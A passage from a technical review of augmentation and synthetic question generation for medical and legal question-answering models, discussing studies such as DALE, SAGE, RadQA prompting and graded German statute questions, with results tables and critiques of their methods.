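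In a worse sample, the question is about patients with a deletion at 1p21.3, on chromosome 1, but the substituted passage describes a deletion at 2q22.3, on chromosome 2. The marked answer is the same, so the example trains the model to ignore which deletion the question is about. Masked-model substitution produced a similar mismatch when it changed "database" to "method" in a passage meant to answer a question beginning "Which database". The team tried a consistency check on the altered passages, but scores were better without it because it left far fewer examples.

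These errors evidently did not cancel the benefit on BioASQ, whose snippets are short and already selected as relevant. In a full patient record, a model often has to choose between two doses or two dates, so learning to ignore such details would do more damage.

### Smaller gains in other experiments

Longpre and colleagues found no benefit from back-translation. They trained a larger model, XLNet, on six general datasets and tested it on six unfamiliar ones, including BioASQ. Without back-translation, it reached an F1 of 73.00 on BioASQ. They then tried twelve combinations of how often to reword questions and passages and which examples to favour. All twelve scored lower on BioASQ, between 69.60 and 72.89. The average over the six unfamiliar datasets also fell, from 68.07 to at most 67.54.

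This contradicts the BioASQ gains less directly than it seems to. Longpre's team had over half a million general training examples, already varied in wording, but no biomedical ones. Pappas and colleagues reworded 2,848 biomedical examples. Rewording is more likely to help when the original examples are few and come from the same field as the test. The translation systems also differed, as Longpre's team trained their own and Pappas's team used Google Translate.

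But a small dataset doesn't guarantee a gain. Bojic, Halim and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-centric Framework for Improving Domain-specific Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, reworded the questions in four biomedical datasets by paraphrasing, synonym replacement and back-translation through 25 languages. In most of their experiments the new questions replaced the originals, so the training set stayed the same size. They report a 40% improvement in marking answers on BioASQ, where exact match rose from 5.2% to 7.3%, or from five right answers to seven on 96 test questions. They also reported whichever variant had the best test score, and the best of many attempts will often beat a baseline by a question or two through luck. On cpgQA, a set of questions about clinical guidelines, back-translation lowered exact match from 50.9% to 46.4% even with the best of the 25 languages.

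Bojic and colleagues saw larger gains in retrieval, the earlier step of finding the right passage in a collection. On COVID-QA, combining all the training sets that had helped individually raised the share of questions whose top result was the right passage from 42.5% to 60.2%, or about 20 more of the 113 test questions. Some of that gain came from a better choice of wrong passages for the model to learn from. Retrieval may benefit more because the model has to recognise the same request in many different wordings.

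Results on yes-or-no questions are also mixed. Basu, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Using Weak Supervision and Data Augmentation in Question Answering*, altered the training texts of PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research articles. They reduced words to their dictionary forms, or replaced Greek and Latin medical terms with their parts or plain meanings, so that "dacryoadenitis" became "tear gland inflammation". Adding the altered texts to the originals left accuracy at 66% in all three attempts. Replacing the originals with the altered texts gave 72% in the best of twelve training schedules. If the improvement is real, it came from making the terms easier for the model to process, not from adding examples.

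Rewrites that preserve meaning better don't necessarily make better training examples. In *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications*, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) tested augmentation on a classification task, labelling each sentence of a trial report with the item it covers, such as sample size. They compared rewrites by GPT-4 with Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which randomly deletes, inserts and swaps words and replaces some with synonyms. GPT-4 largely kept the meaning, but the random edits often changed it. Yet a basic model's F1 was 0.64 without augmentation, 0.65 with GPT-4's rewrites and 0.66 with a version of EDA that uses medical synonyms. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no method improved the team's best model, which also used the neighbouring sentences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that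 rewriting existing sentences adds too little variety. GPT-4 also had to invent the neighbouring sentences, which may not have fitted.

Rewording examples can reduce accuracy when the task depends on exact meaning. In *Identifying the Question Similarity of Regulatory Documents in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2023), Saraswat, Li and Jiang of the drug company Eli Lilly trained models to recognise whether two questions about drug approval have the same answer. Their best model classified 90.66% of 150 test pairs correctly. Adding back-translated examples reduced this to 85.33%, and replacing drug and disease names with synonyms reduced it to 79.33%, or 17 fewer correct pairs. Both methods lowered accuracy in every setting tested.

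### DALE and the fixed phrases of law

In *DALE*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023) argue that rewording is the wrong approach to legal text because lawyers reuse fixed phrases and seldom reword them. Their samples include the clause "Buyer has full power and authority to enter into this Agreement." A program that substitutes synonyms changed "full power and authority" to "full-of-the-moon major power and self-assurance". ChatGPT kept the meaning, but its version no longer sounds like a contract. Training on either version would expose a model to wording that rarely appears in real legal text.

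DALE instead keeps the legal style and changes the content around it. It starts by finding phrases that recur across legal documents, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. For two words a and b:

PMI = log [p(ab) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p is the share of the text that each word or pair makes up. If "good" is one word in 1,000 and "standing" one in 10,000, they would appear side by side by chance once in 10 million words. If they actually appear together once in 100,000 words, that is a hundred times as often as expected by chance. For longer phrases, DALE calculates the measure for every way of splitting the phrase and takes the lowest value.

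PMI also favours rare names, since the two halves of an unusual name almost always occur together. Ghosh's team therefore multiplied it by a discount:

log f / (log c + log f)

where f is how often the phrase occurs and c is a cut-off for rare phrases. If c is 1,000, a name that occurs 10 times keeps a quarter of its PMI and a stock phrase that occurs 100,000 times keeps 62.5%.

The team then hid most of the recurring phrases in 4.1 million legal documents and trained BART, a model that repairs damaged text, to restore them. For example, in a question about whether a court was wrong to dismiss "Morgans appeal", the program hides "Did the superior court abuse its discretion" but leaves the name, because guessing a name would teach the model nothing about law. Restoring the phrase teaches it how lawyers write. To make new examples, DALE hides parts of a real training example and fills the gaps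 with new text.

Only one of the team's 13 test datasets, CaseHOLD, tests question answering. The task is to choose which of several statements correctly describes what a court decided in a cited case. The other datasets involve labelling documents, clauses or names, or deciding whether a contract supports a statement. The CaseHOLD scores below are F1, averaged over three runs.

| Real examples | Real only | With back-translation | With ChatGPT rewording | With DALE |
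|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.92 | 55.69 | 54.67 | 63.71 |
| 200 | 66.38 | 65.72 | 60.83 | 68.14 |
| 500 | 70.06 | 69.29 | 62.57 | 71.53 |
| 1,000 | 70.80 | 69.74 | 67.59 | 72.70 |

The 30-point gain at 100 examples is mostly because the baseline had barely started to learn. With 20 passes through 100 examples in batches of 16, the model was updated only about 140 times, and every kind of augmentation increased that number. Another 100 real examples helped more than DALE did. With 200 or more examples, DALE added between 1.5 and 1.9 points, while back-translation and ChatGPT's rewording made the model worse. These results support the case against rewording, but they come from a single question-answering dataset.

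DALE would also be risky for questions about a particular document. It turned a clause about a borrower organised under "the laws of the jurisdiction of its organization" into one about a company in Delaware. The same label would be correct for both clauses in a classification task, but the old answer to "Where is the borrower organised?" would be wrong. In another sample, DALE took a sentence about where a company posts its latest terms and added a right to stop using the services at any time.

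### Negated statutes in COLIEE

COLIEE, a yearly competition in legal language processing, includes a task in which systems decide whether given articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a statement from the bar exam. Because the answer is yes or no, a program can make a "no" example by reversing a rule, for instance by changing *A minor must obtain a parent's consent to make a contract* to *A minor need not obtain a parent's consent to make a contract*.

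Yoshioka and colleagues used this idea in 2021, according to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023). For a "yes" example, they paired a sentence from the code with itself. For a "no" example, they paired it with a version whose legal outcome they had reversed. Such pairs take little effort to make and are usually correct, but they are also easy, because a model can solve them by checking whether the two sentences are identical. The real exam may describe a situation in quite different words from the code.

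*ParaLaw Nets* (2021) applied negation to a related task, in which the system judges a statement without seeing the articles. It treated sentences from the Civil Code as lawful and their negations as unlawful. It also negated the competition's own statements and reversed their labels. This is less safe because, although negating a correct rule usually makes it false, a false rule can still be false after it is negated. For example, if the law sets no deadline for a refund, "The seller must pay the refund within a week" and "The seller must not pay the refund within a week" are both false, but the program would label the second one true.

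The ParaLaw team expanded the collection to 7,000 sentences through augmentation, then set aside 10% for choosing between models. If they drew these at random, about nine in ten of the held-out sentences had their original or negated version in the training set. This overlap didn't affect the competition's blind test, but it may have made the validation scores a poor guide to results on that test.

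*Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022), a thesis that lists negation rules, reports 49.0% accuracy for a small neural network on the task with articles and 57.1% on the task without them. Guessing gets about 50%. Because the two tasks differ, the gap between the scores doesn't show how much adding negated sentences helped.

Other entrants reworded statements while trying to keep the answer the same. *CAPTAIN at COLIEE 2023* (2024) describes a system that used a Japanese masked language model to produce similar bar-exam questions. The model tends to suggest words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which is a serious problem here because the answer to many exam statements depends on a single condition.

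### Edits that change the answer

The examples below show how small an edit can be and still reverse the answer.

| Original | After the edit | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord shall return the deposit | The landlord may return the deposit | Must the landlord return the deposit? | Yes becomes no |
| We do not share your location | We do share your location | Does the company share my location? | No becomes yes |
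| Atenolol 50 mg daily | Atenolol 25 mg daily | Does the patient take 50 mg a day? | Yes becomes no |
| A single-arm trial | A randomised trial | Did the trial have a comparison group? | No becomes yes |

An ordinary augmentation program could produce each of these. "Shall" and "may" occur in the same kinds of sentence, as do different doses of the same drug, so methods that use embeddings or masked models can swap one for the other. If a program randomly deletes each word with a probability of 10%, about one in ten altered copies of a privacy policy's key sentence will lose its "not". The last row is adapted from the test data of Saraswat and colleagues, in which two otherwise identical questions count as different because one has "randomized" where the other has "single".

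How often altering a passage makes its answer wrong depends on how the dataset stores answers. An extractive example stores the answer's position in the passage. If the question is "What dose does the patient take?" and a program changes 50 mg to 25 mg, the marked span now reads "25 mg", which is correct for the new passage. A free-text example stores the answer separately, so it would still give the old dose, and a stored yes or no can become wrong in the same way. The same program can therefore be fairly safe for RadQA, which is extractive, but unsafe for bar-exam questions.

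A simple precaution is to give the program a list of words it must not change, including negations, numbers, units, drug names, and the words "shall", "must", "may", "left" and "right". In law the list would also need defined terms and words that introduce exceptions, such as "unless". In a short section of a statute, that may leave very few words to change.

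## Generating questions from medical documents

Writing new questions about other documents can give a model examples on subjects that the experts never covered, which altering existing examples can't do. A hospital with a few hundred labelled questions may have many thousands of unlabelled reports to use. But a program has to supply both the question and the answer, and no expert has checked either.

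### Answer first

Around 2020, researchers usually started with the answer. Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, used four steps:

1. A model reads a passage without any question and marks stretches of text that look like answers.
2. A second model receives the passage and one of those stretches, and writes a question that the stretch would answer.
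3. A third model answers the question afresh. If its answer differs from the stretch chosen in step 1, the program discards the pair. This is round-trip filtering.
4. The question-answering model trains on the remaining pairs.

Given the sentence "She started apixaban after a scan showed a clot in her left leg", step 1 might pick "apixaban" as the answer, and step 2 might write the question "Which drug did she start?" If step 1 instead picks "showed a clot in her", no sensible question fits.

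A model trained on 19.9 million generated questions about Wikipedia reached an exact match of 88.4% on SQuAD, against 87.7% for one trained on SQuAD's 87,599 human questions. But the generators were trained on those human questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a team could do without them. When Puri and colleagues kept the human answers and replaced only the questions, exact match rose with the size of the generator, from 76.6% at 117 million parameters to 84.9% at 8.3 billion. Human questions gave 86.3%. Matching the generated answers to the kind found in SQuAD made a larger difference, raising exact match by 19.8 points.

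### Question first

For a passage c, a question q and an answer a, the procedure above draws pairs from

p(a | c) × p(q | a, c)

A generator can also start with the question:

p(q | c) × p(a | q, c)

Both products equal the joint probability p(q, a | c), so a perfect model would produce the same pairs in either order. Real models do not, probably because choosing an answer is hard without a question. Almost any phrase could answer something, whereas a particular question usually has one answer with fairly clear boundaries.

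In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a single BART model on SQuAD to write both the question and the answer. They compared a version that wrote the answer first with one that wrote the question first. In a third version, the model wrote a question, then reread the passage together with that question before answering.

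The team ran each version on 100,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. BART generated ten question-answer pairs per abstract, and the team kept the five with the highest probability under the model. They also dropped the 10–15% of pairs whose answer did not occur in the passage. They trained a small BERT model on the remaining pairs and tested it on 1,504 BioASQ questions. The same model trained only on SQuAD had an exact match of 44.35% and an F1 of 56.06.

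| Generator | Exact match, generated data only | F1, generated data only | Exact match, with SQuAD | F1, with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, answer first | 35.31 | 46.80 | 39.43 | 50.42 |
| One model, answer first | 39.49 | 52.11 | 42.89 | 54.90 |
| One model, question first | 42.49 | 51.95 | 45.74 | 55.06 |
| One model, question first, second reading | 46.74 | 57.76 | 48.40 | 58.33 |

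Both answer-first methods produced a worse model than training on SQuAD alone. The best method raised exact match by about four points, or some 61 questions, without any human-written biomedical questions. Shakeri and colleagues think the generating model chooses better answer spans when it already has the question, since otherwise it may include stray words or only part of an answer. The scores fit that explanation. In the one-model versions trained on generated data alone, switching to question first raised exact match by three points but barely changed F1, as one would expect if the trained model had mainly learned where answers begin and end. The benefit of adding SQuAD to the best version is less certain, because a later table in the paper swaps the results with and without SQuAD.

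The questions still contained errors. One abstract gives 87.1–99.9% as the confidence limits for the specificity of a cancer marker, but the generator gave that range as the answer to a question about "the mutation analysis" instead. The generator also wrote only the kinds of question it had learned from SQuAD, and a doctor consulting a patient's record may ask quite different ones.

### Prompting for questions on RadQA

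By 2024 a general language model could write questions from instructions alone. Bai and colleagues tested this on RadQA with two models that are now well behind the best, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8B. They gave each model a radiology report and asked for questions that a medical professional would want the scan to answer. In a second prompt, they asked it to quote the answer from the report or reply that the question was unanswerable. Some questions therefore turn out to be unanswerable, whereas an answer-first generator starts every question from an existing answer.

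Plain prompting tends to produce easy questions. One X-ray report says the patient was lying down, which allowed only "limited assessment for free air". A model might generate the question "What is the assessment of air?", which is easy to answer by looking for the word "air". A harder question about the same sentence is "Is there any evidence of gastrointestinal perforation?" Finding the relevant sentence then requires knowing that a hole in the gut can let air escape into the abdomen. A doctor who hasn't read the report is much more likely to ask the second question.

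Bai and colleagues made two changes to the prompt. They told the model not to use any words from the report in its questions. They also had it summarise the report under five headings (symptoms, medical conditions, areas examined, patient history and diagnostic techniques) and then write questions from the summary without reusing the summary's words.

For each prompt, they took 64 reports and generated five questions per report. The model answered every question twice, once from the findings and once from the impression, which made 640 question-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned BioClin-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on medical text. The scores are F1 on RadQA's human-written test questions, averaged over three runs.

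| Prompt | Llama3-8B as generator | GPT-4o as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| Plain request, with increasing randomness | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Each question starts with a different word | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| No words from the report | 57.8 | 63.7 |
| Summary, then plain request | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| Summary, then no words from it | 60.8 | 65.0 |

Most of the improvement came from forbidding the use of the report's words in the questions. With GPT-4o, the summary added only another 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Making the questions more varied did not help by itself, and both attempts to do so with GPT-4o lowered the score.

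Without any training on RadQA, the generators GPT-4o and Llama3-8B answered its test questions with F1 scores of 64.8 and 59.7. The small models trained on their output did about as well.

### Why the harder questions helped

The team sorted questions by whether they shared any words with the report, ignoring common words such as "the", and whether the report answered them. The first three columns below give the mix of questions GPT-4o generated for the same 64 reports. The last two give the share of test questions that the trained models got right, counting any overlap with the gold answer as correct.

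| Type of question | Physicians' questions | Plain prompt | Summary, no shared words | Test score, plain prompt | Test score, summary, no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, answerable | 43.8% | 57.8% | 35.2% | 72.9% | 79.2% |
| Shared words, unanswerable | 3.7% | 15.6% | 10.2% | 58.1% | 52.7% |
| No shared words, answerable | 29.5% | 4.2% | 24.2% | 55.6% | 72.6% |
| No shared words, unanswerable | 23.0% | 22.4% | 30.5% | 94.3% | 86.8% |

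GPT-4o did not strictly follow the instruction. About 45% of the questions in the third column still share a word with the report, which happens to be close to the physicians' 47.5%.

With the plain prompt, 84% of the questions without shared words were unanswerable (22.4 out of 26.6 percentage points). A model trained on them could learn to give no answer whenever the words don't match, which would explain why it did so well on unanswerable questions of this type and so badly on answerable ones. The better prompt reduced the proportion to 56%, compared with 44% for the physicians' questions.

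Overall, the share of correct answers rose six points, from 70.8% to 76.8%. Weighted by how common each type is in the test set, answerable questions added 7.8 points and unanswerable ones subtracted 1.7. The loss is uncertain because scores on unanswerable questions varied a lot between runs, but it matters in a hospital, where a model that marks an irrelevant sentence may be worse than one that marks nothing.

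### More reports, and better answers

Bai and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using between 8 and 803 reports and 5, 10 or 20 questions for each. Asking more questions about each report helped with only eight reports but not with 64, though adding more reports still raised the score. The best score, again counting any overlap as correct, was 79.2%, with all 803 reports and five questions each. That is 2.4 points higher than with 64 reports, using over twelve times as much text. A radiology report averages only about 71 words, so a generator can probably produce only a few distinct questions from each one.

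The team tested whether generated questions or generated answers limited the model more by comparing three training sets: physicians' questions with human answers, the same questions with GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o's questions with its own answers. With few reports, the physicians' questions gave clearly better results than the generated ones. With 256 reports or more, most of that advantage disappeared when GPT-4o answered both sets of questions, but the set with human answers stayed ahead. With enough reports, then, the generated answers limited the result more than the generated questions did.

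Two published samples show how an answer can go wrong. For the report about free air, one prompt produced the perforation question with the answer "limited assessment for free air", which is at least relevant. With the summary, GPT-4o generated a question about "gastrointestinal perforation or obstruction" and the answer that the bowel gas pattern "appears grossly normal". That finding is relevant to obstruction but doesn't rule out a perforation. A model trained on this pair could learn to give a reassuring answer to a question that the X-ray could not answer.

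These results suggest that a few hours of an expert's time are better spent correcting answers than writing more questions, which a language model can already do fairly well.

### SAGE: questions from subject headings

Some clinics have few documents they can use, or no computer powerful enough to run a strong generator. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these clinics that uses Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the US National Library of Medicine's vocabulary for indexing articles. Each heading has a short definition, synonyms and a list of aspects, such as pathology or adverse effects. The generator was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that can run locally.

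SAGE starts with 1,000 existing exam questions and finds the medical headings in each. If a question has one heading, the generator receives its definition and one aspect, and writes a multiple-choice question about them. If a question has several, the generator receives two sample questions and writes a new one that connects the headings, often as a patient case. The model then answers each new question three more times, and SAGE keeps the question if the majority agrees with the original answer. Any new headings in the accepted questions become starting points for the next round.

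In the paper's example, the heading "Chronic Pain" with the aspect "pathology" leads to a question about receptors in "dorsal root ganglion neurons", nerve cells near the spine. SAGE takes several headings from that question, including "Ganglion Cysts", and the next question describes a woman with a lump on her wrist. The program finds headings by matching words, which is probably why it chose "Ganglion Cysts" even though these cysts are unrelated to nerve ganglia. The new question is still usable, although its explanation includes the false claim that the cyst arises from "the ganglia of the tendon sheaths".

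Li and colleagues compared the program's headings with those from the library's own online tool for 1,000 questions. Only 56% of the program's headings matched the tool's, and the program found 12% of the headings that the tool listed. Replacing the program with the online tool gave almost the same final accuracy, 68.14% against 68.12%, but took 48 seconds per question instead of 1.3 and sent the text to an outside server. Rough headings seem good enough to steer the generator towards varied subjects.

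The team fine-tuned an untuned version of Qwen3-4B on 10,000 generated questions. The table gives the model's average accuracy on five medical benchmarks, and on those five plus five harder ones.

| Training data | Five benchmarks | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 starting questions only | 63.40 | 56.98 |
| SAGE | 68.12 | 59.79 |
| SAGE with a single round | 66.45 | 58.51 |
| SAGE without parallel candidates | 66.81 | 58.33 |
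| SAGE without single-heading questions | 66.21 | 58.17 |
| SAGE without multi-heading questions | 66.13 | 59.62 |

Three complete repetitions of SAGE averaged 68.05 on the five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the gain over the starting questions did not come from one lucky run. But three-quarters of the 4.7-point gain comes from the medical part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 43.85% to 61.54%. Accuracy fell by about two points on MedQA and by about four on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The case for multi-heading questions is also weaker than it appears from the five-benchmark average, since removing them lowered that average by two points but barely lowered the average across all ten benchmarks.

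SAGE also beat four methods that generate questions from documents, which averaged between 46% and 50% on the five benchmarks. In the main comparison, the documents were MeSH definitions of a few sentences each. Switching one of the methods to PubMed abstracts raised its average only slightly, from 49.98% to 50.64%. But the methods also differ in the form of their questions. A sample from another of the four is a short factual question with a one-sentence answer, while SAGE generates exam questions with options and an explanation, the same form as most of the tests. The comparison therefore probably measures format as well as content, and it doesn't show that documents are a poor source.

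SAGE also depends partly on large models, because its 1,000 starting questions come from a public collection with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Clinicians might have caught errors like the one about the tendon sheaths, but they did not review the full set of generated questions.

### MeditronFO: questions from guidelines

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a much larger generator, gpt-oss-120b, on 14,192 clinical guidelines from 16 sources. About half came from Drugs.com, a medicines reference site, and the rest from bodies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the World Health Organization. They gave the generator one complete guideline at a time and asked it to write ten multiple-choice patient cases that a reader could answer from the guideline alone, with wrong options that reflect common clinical mistakes.

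Before the main run, four clinicians reviewed sample questions and rewrote the prompts. They narrowed an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments because an older treatment may be the best one available in a poor country. They asked for more detail about the patient's circumstances and how the illness developed. They also dropped a requirement that questions be evidence-based, which makes sense only for answers, and removed low-quality sources and wording that assumed an American setting.

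The generator then answered each question again, up to eight times, and the team discarded the question if it never reached the original answer. That left 129,767 guideline questions. The complete training set had 533,888 examples, including public questions, generated exam-style questions and the vignettes described earlier. gpt-oss-120b wrote all the training answers, even for questions written by people.

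One clinician checked 60 generated items from an earlier version and rejected ten. The team then regenerated answers that had been cut off and introduced the rule about discarding questions. Two language models checked samples of the final set and flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of the items they checked. The true share of faulty examples may be higher, because each model had found only three of the six factual errors that the clinician identified.

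Training on the whole set raised the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks from 50.6% to 55.9% for Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, and from 46.5% to 49.8% for its 8-billion-parameter version. Three of the other four models showed no clear change. The fourth, OLMo-2-32B, gained 4.9 points. Its gain fell to 1.7 points when the team also counted answers in an unexpected format, so part of it came from learning how to present an answer. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains, from less than one point to 3.4 points, after training on a mixture of public and generated medical data.

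Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained the Apertus models, leaving out a different part of the data each time, to measure what each part contributed. The table shows the change in the average multiple-choice score, in points.

| Removed from training | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | −2.19 | −3.39 |
| Generated exam-style questions | −1.04 | −1.03 |
| Guideline questions | +0.54 | −0.73 |
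| Generated vignettes | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| All generated questions | −0.79 | −1.81 |

Removing the guideline questions made no clear difference. The apparent loss was only slightly larger than the 0.65-point difference between two training runs of the 70B model on the complete set. The public questions mattered most, which is unsurprising because many come from the same collections as the tests. They account for about 3.5 points of the 70B model's 5.3-point gain, and the three generated sets together account for the other 1.8.

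Generated questions helped more when the test consisted of open-ended cases. A language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. The 8B model trained on all the data won 75.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, while the one trained only on public questions won 65.7%. For the 70B model, the figures were 89.1% and 84.6%. The difference is hard to interpret because some of the generated data imitates the kind of case used in this test, and the models without generated data trained for less than a quarter as many steps.

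As a side effect, the training also made Apertus-70B worse at following precise instructions, such as keeping to a word limit. Its score on a test of this skill fell from 63.4% to 42.9%, a drop that would be noticeable to a hospital that wants answers in a fixed format.

### Choosing a source, a style and a place to run the generator

The best source text is usually the kind that the model will read in use. When Shakeri and colleagues generated questions from different collections and tested on BioASQ, PubMed abstracts gave an F1 of 57.76, compared with 55.59 for film plots, 55.25 for news articles and 52.56 for web pages for general search questions. A model for radiology reports likewise needs questions generated from radiology reports. Guidelines and subject headings suit a model that answers from general medical knowledge, but a model can't learn from them how to find a dose in a long,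 untidy record.

Generated questions should resemble those the system's users will ask. Forbidding questions from reusing the report's words worked on RadQA because its physicians had written their questions without seeing the findings. The same rule did less well on MIMIC-QA, whose questions mostly reuse the record's wording. A prompt could also correct the difference in length. The physicians' questions averaged about 7 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 12 even with the best prompt. Twenty real questions collected from a ward would be a useful guide to both wording and length.

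A training set needs unanswerable questions if users will ask about things the document may not mention. In the comparison above, about 41% of the questions from the best prompt were unanswerable, compared with 27% of the physicians' questions. Discarding some of the generated ones would be an easy way to bring the proportions closer, but nobody has shown that this would recover the lost accuracy. An expert should check a sample of the questions marked unanswerable, because the generator may have missed the answer. Exam questions always have a right option, so neither SAGE nor the guideline questions teach a model when to give no answer.

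Whether patient text may go to an outside service depends on the law, the hospital's rules and any dataset licence, like the one that restricted how Bai and colleagues could use GPT-4o. Generating all 640 pairs with their best prompt cost about $1.26, so price was hardly an obstacle. When they avoided the outside service by running Llama3-8B on their own machines, F1 was about four points lower. That gap may well be smaller now, since a hospital with suitable hardware can run a much stronger open model, such as gpt-oss-120b. SAGE needs no patient records if its starting questions come from public exams.

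Question-answer pairs generated from patient records need the same protection as the records, even if the generator runs inside the hospital. Extractive answers quote the record, and even a question can reveal a rare diagnosis.

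## Generating questions from statutes, policies and contracts

A legal question can usually be answered from a specific text, such as a statute or contract, so a generator can write both the question and the answer from that text. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), general language models such as GPT-4 wrote most of the data used to fine-tune legal models. Several teams gave the generator the relevant statutes to keep it from making up law.

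### What a legal example has to get right

An answer can agree with the generator's source text and still be legally wrong. The German Civil Code lets a landlord end a lease if the tenant falls far enough behind with the rent. A temporary rule in a separate act suspended this for rent due between April and June 2020 if the tenant couldn't pay because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A generator given only the Civil Code would produce the answer that a landlord could evict a tenant who lost her job that spring. If it were given only the temporary rule, it might apply the same protection to rent missed in 2024. A good example has to combine the two provisions, give the dates and the pandemic condition, and identify the country.

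Clients rarely know which provision applies or what lawyers call it. They ask "Can my landlord throw me out?", and a model trained only on questions about "termination for good cause" may not connect the two.

In a contract, the exception to a rule may be several pages away or hidden in a definition, so a generator that receives one clause at a time can miss it. A question generated from a single clause can also mislead. *Enhancing legal question answering with data generation and knowledge distillation* (Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, 2025) includes an example based on the terms of use of Parsec, a company that may close an account "at any time for any reason". The generated question asks for one specific reason, and the answer is a breach of the terms. The text supports that answer, but a user could wrongly conclude that Parsec won't close an account if its owner follows the rules.

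### Four levels of difficulty for German statutes

Bashir and colleagues generated training examples from Germany's Civil Code, Criminal Code, Social Code and Basic Law (the constitution). They compared two methods. The simpler one used a single prompt that asked GPT-4 for questions and answers about one section. The other used a separate prompt for each of four levels of difficulty.

Section 857 of the Civil Code, a single sentence providing that possession passes to the heir, shows the difference. The single prompt produced a question about which law and provision govern "the inheritability of possession", with the answer "BGB § 857" (BGB is the German abbreviation for the Civil Code). Hardly any client would ask that. The graded prompts produced the questions below, which are shortened. The last two columns count all the examples at each level.

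| Level | Question involving § 857 | Generated | Kept after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what the section provides | What happens to a person's possession after death? | 12,048 | 9,993 |
| 2: a client's question, without naming the law | I am my brother's only heir. Must I wait for a court before I have access to his belongings? | 12,194 | 8,986 |
| 3: a short scenario | An acquaintance takes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives. Did the heir already possess them? | 7,094 | 4,485 |
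| 4: several sections together | A debtor dies during a divorce, after a creditor has seized goods. Which rules cover possession, ownership and the date for calculating the couple's gains? | 441 | 441 |

At every level, the answer had to cite the law and section and use only the supplied text. This discourages invented law, but it can also leave out information a client needs. For example, the level 2 answer states that the heir does not need to wait for court proceedings. That is right about legal possession, but the question was about access, and a bank or landlord may want proof of inheritance first.

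The level 4 example has a more serious problem. Its answer applies § 1384, which sets the date for calculating gains when a marriage ends in divorce, but the marriage in the question ends with a spouse's death. A lawyer would have to look beyond the three supplied sections to decide whether § 1384 still applies. The question also lists the three issues to discuss, so a model can answer it by looking up three rules separately.

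A GPT-4 model, given a second prompt, then reviewed the graded examples against the statute and rejected any that were vague, unsupported or redundant. This cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905. The rejection rate rose from 17% at level 1 to 26% at level 2 and 37% at level 3, perhaps because it is hard to write a realistic scenario without adding something that isn't in the section. Surprisingly, the model rejected nothing at level 4, which makes up less than 2% of the final set. The published review prompt is written for a single clause of the Civil Code, so it may not suit examples that depend on several sections.

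### What the two training sets did

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on each training set. They split the statutes into training and test sets by section. This needs extra care at level 4, where one example can draw on both a training section and a test section.

Two of the four test sets came from held-out sections of the Civil Code. The other two came from LegalMC4, a collection of legal texts from the web, including court decisions. Each LegalMC4 question came with a passage that might contain irrelevant material, much like one a search system would supply. GPT-4.1 judged the open answers. All scores are percentages.

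| Model and training data | LegalMC4, open (732) | Civil Code, open (715) | LegalMC4, multiple choice (1,315) | Civil Code, multiple choice (1,845) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no fine-tuning | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1, single prompt | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1, graded | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3, no fine-tuning | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3, single prompt | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
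| Gemma 3, graded | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.2 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 78.8 |

The graded data raised every score. The single-prompt data helped Gemma on the open questions but lowered Llama's LegalMC4 score by 7.6 points, or about 56 questions. One possible reason is that examples like "BGB § 857" trained Llama to name a provision when the question required an explanation. With either training set, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most one point.

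The difference between the training sets may not be due to the four levels alone, because Bashir and colleagues reviewed only the graded examples. The graded set was also 52% larger, with 23,905 examples against 15,734. Both models went through their training data seven times, so the one trained on the graded set also got 52% more training. The prompts differed too. The graded prompts describe the generator as a lawyer qualified in all four laws, while the published single prompt omits the Civil Code, the subject of two of the tests. To isolate the effect of grading, a team could review both sets in the same way and cut them to the same size.

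### Why the open answers improved more

With the graded data, Gemma's score on the Civil Code rose by 39.6 points for open answers but only 8.1 for multiple choice. Llama's rose by 20.0 and 4.2 points, respectively. The training data did not include the sections in the test, so the models can't have learned them from the generated examples. They must have become better at using what they had already learned, at reading any text they received, or at giving the kind of answer the judge scored highly.

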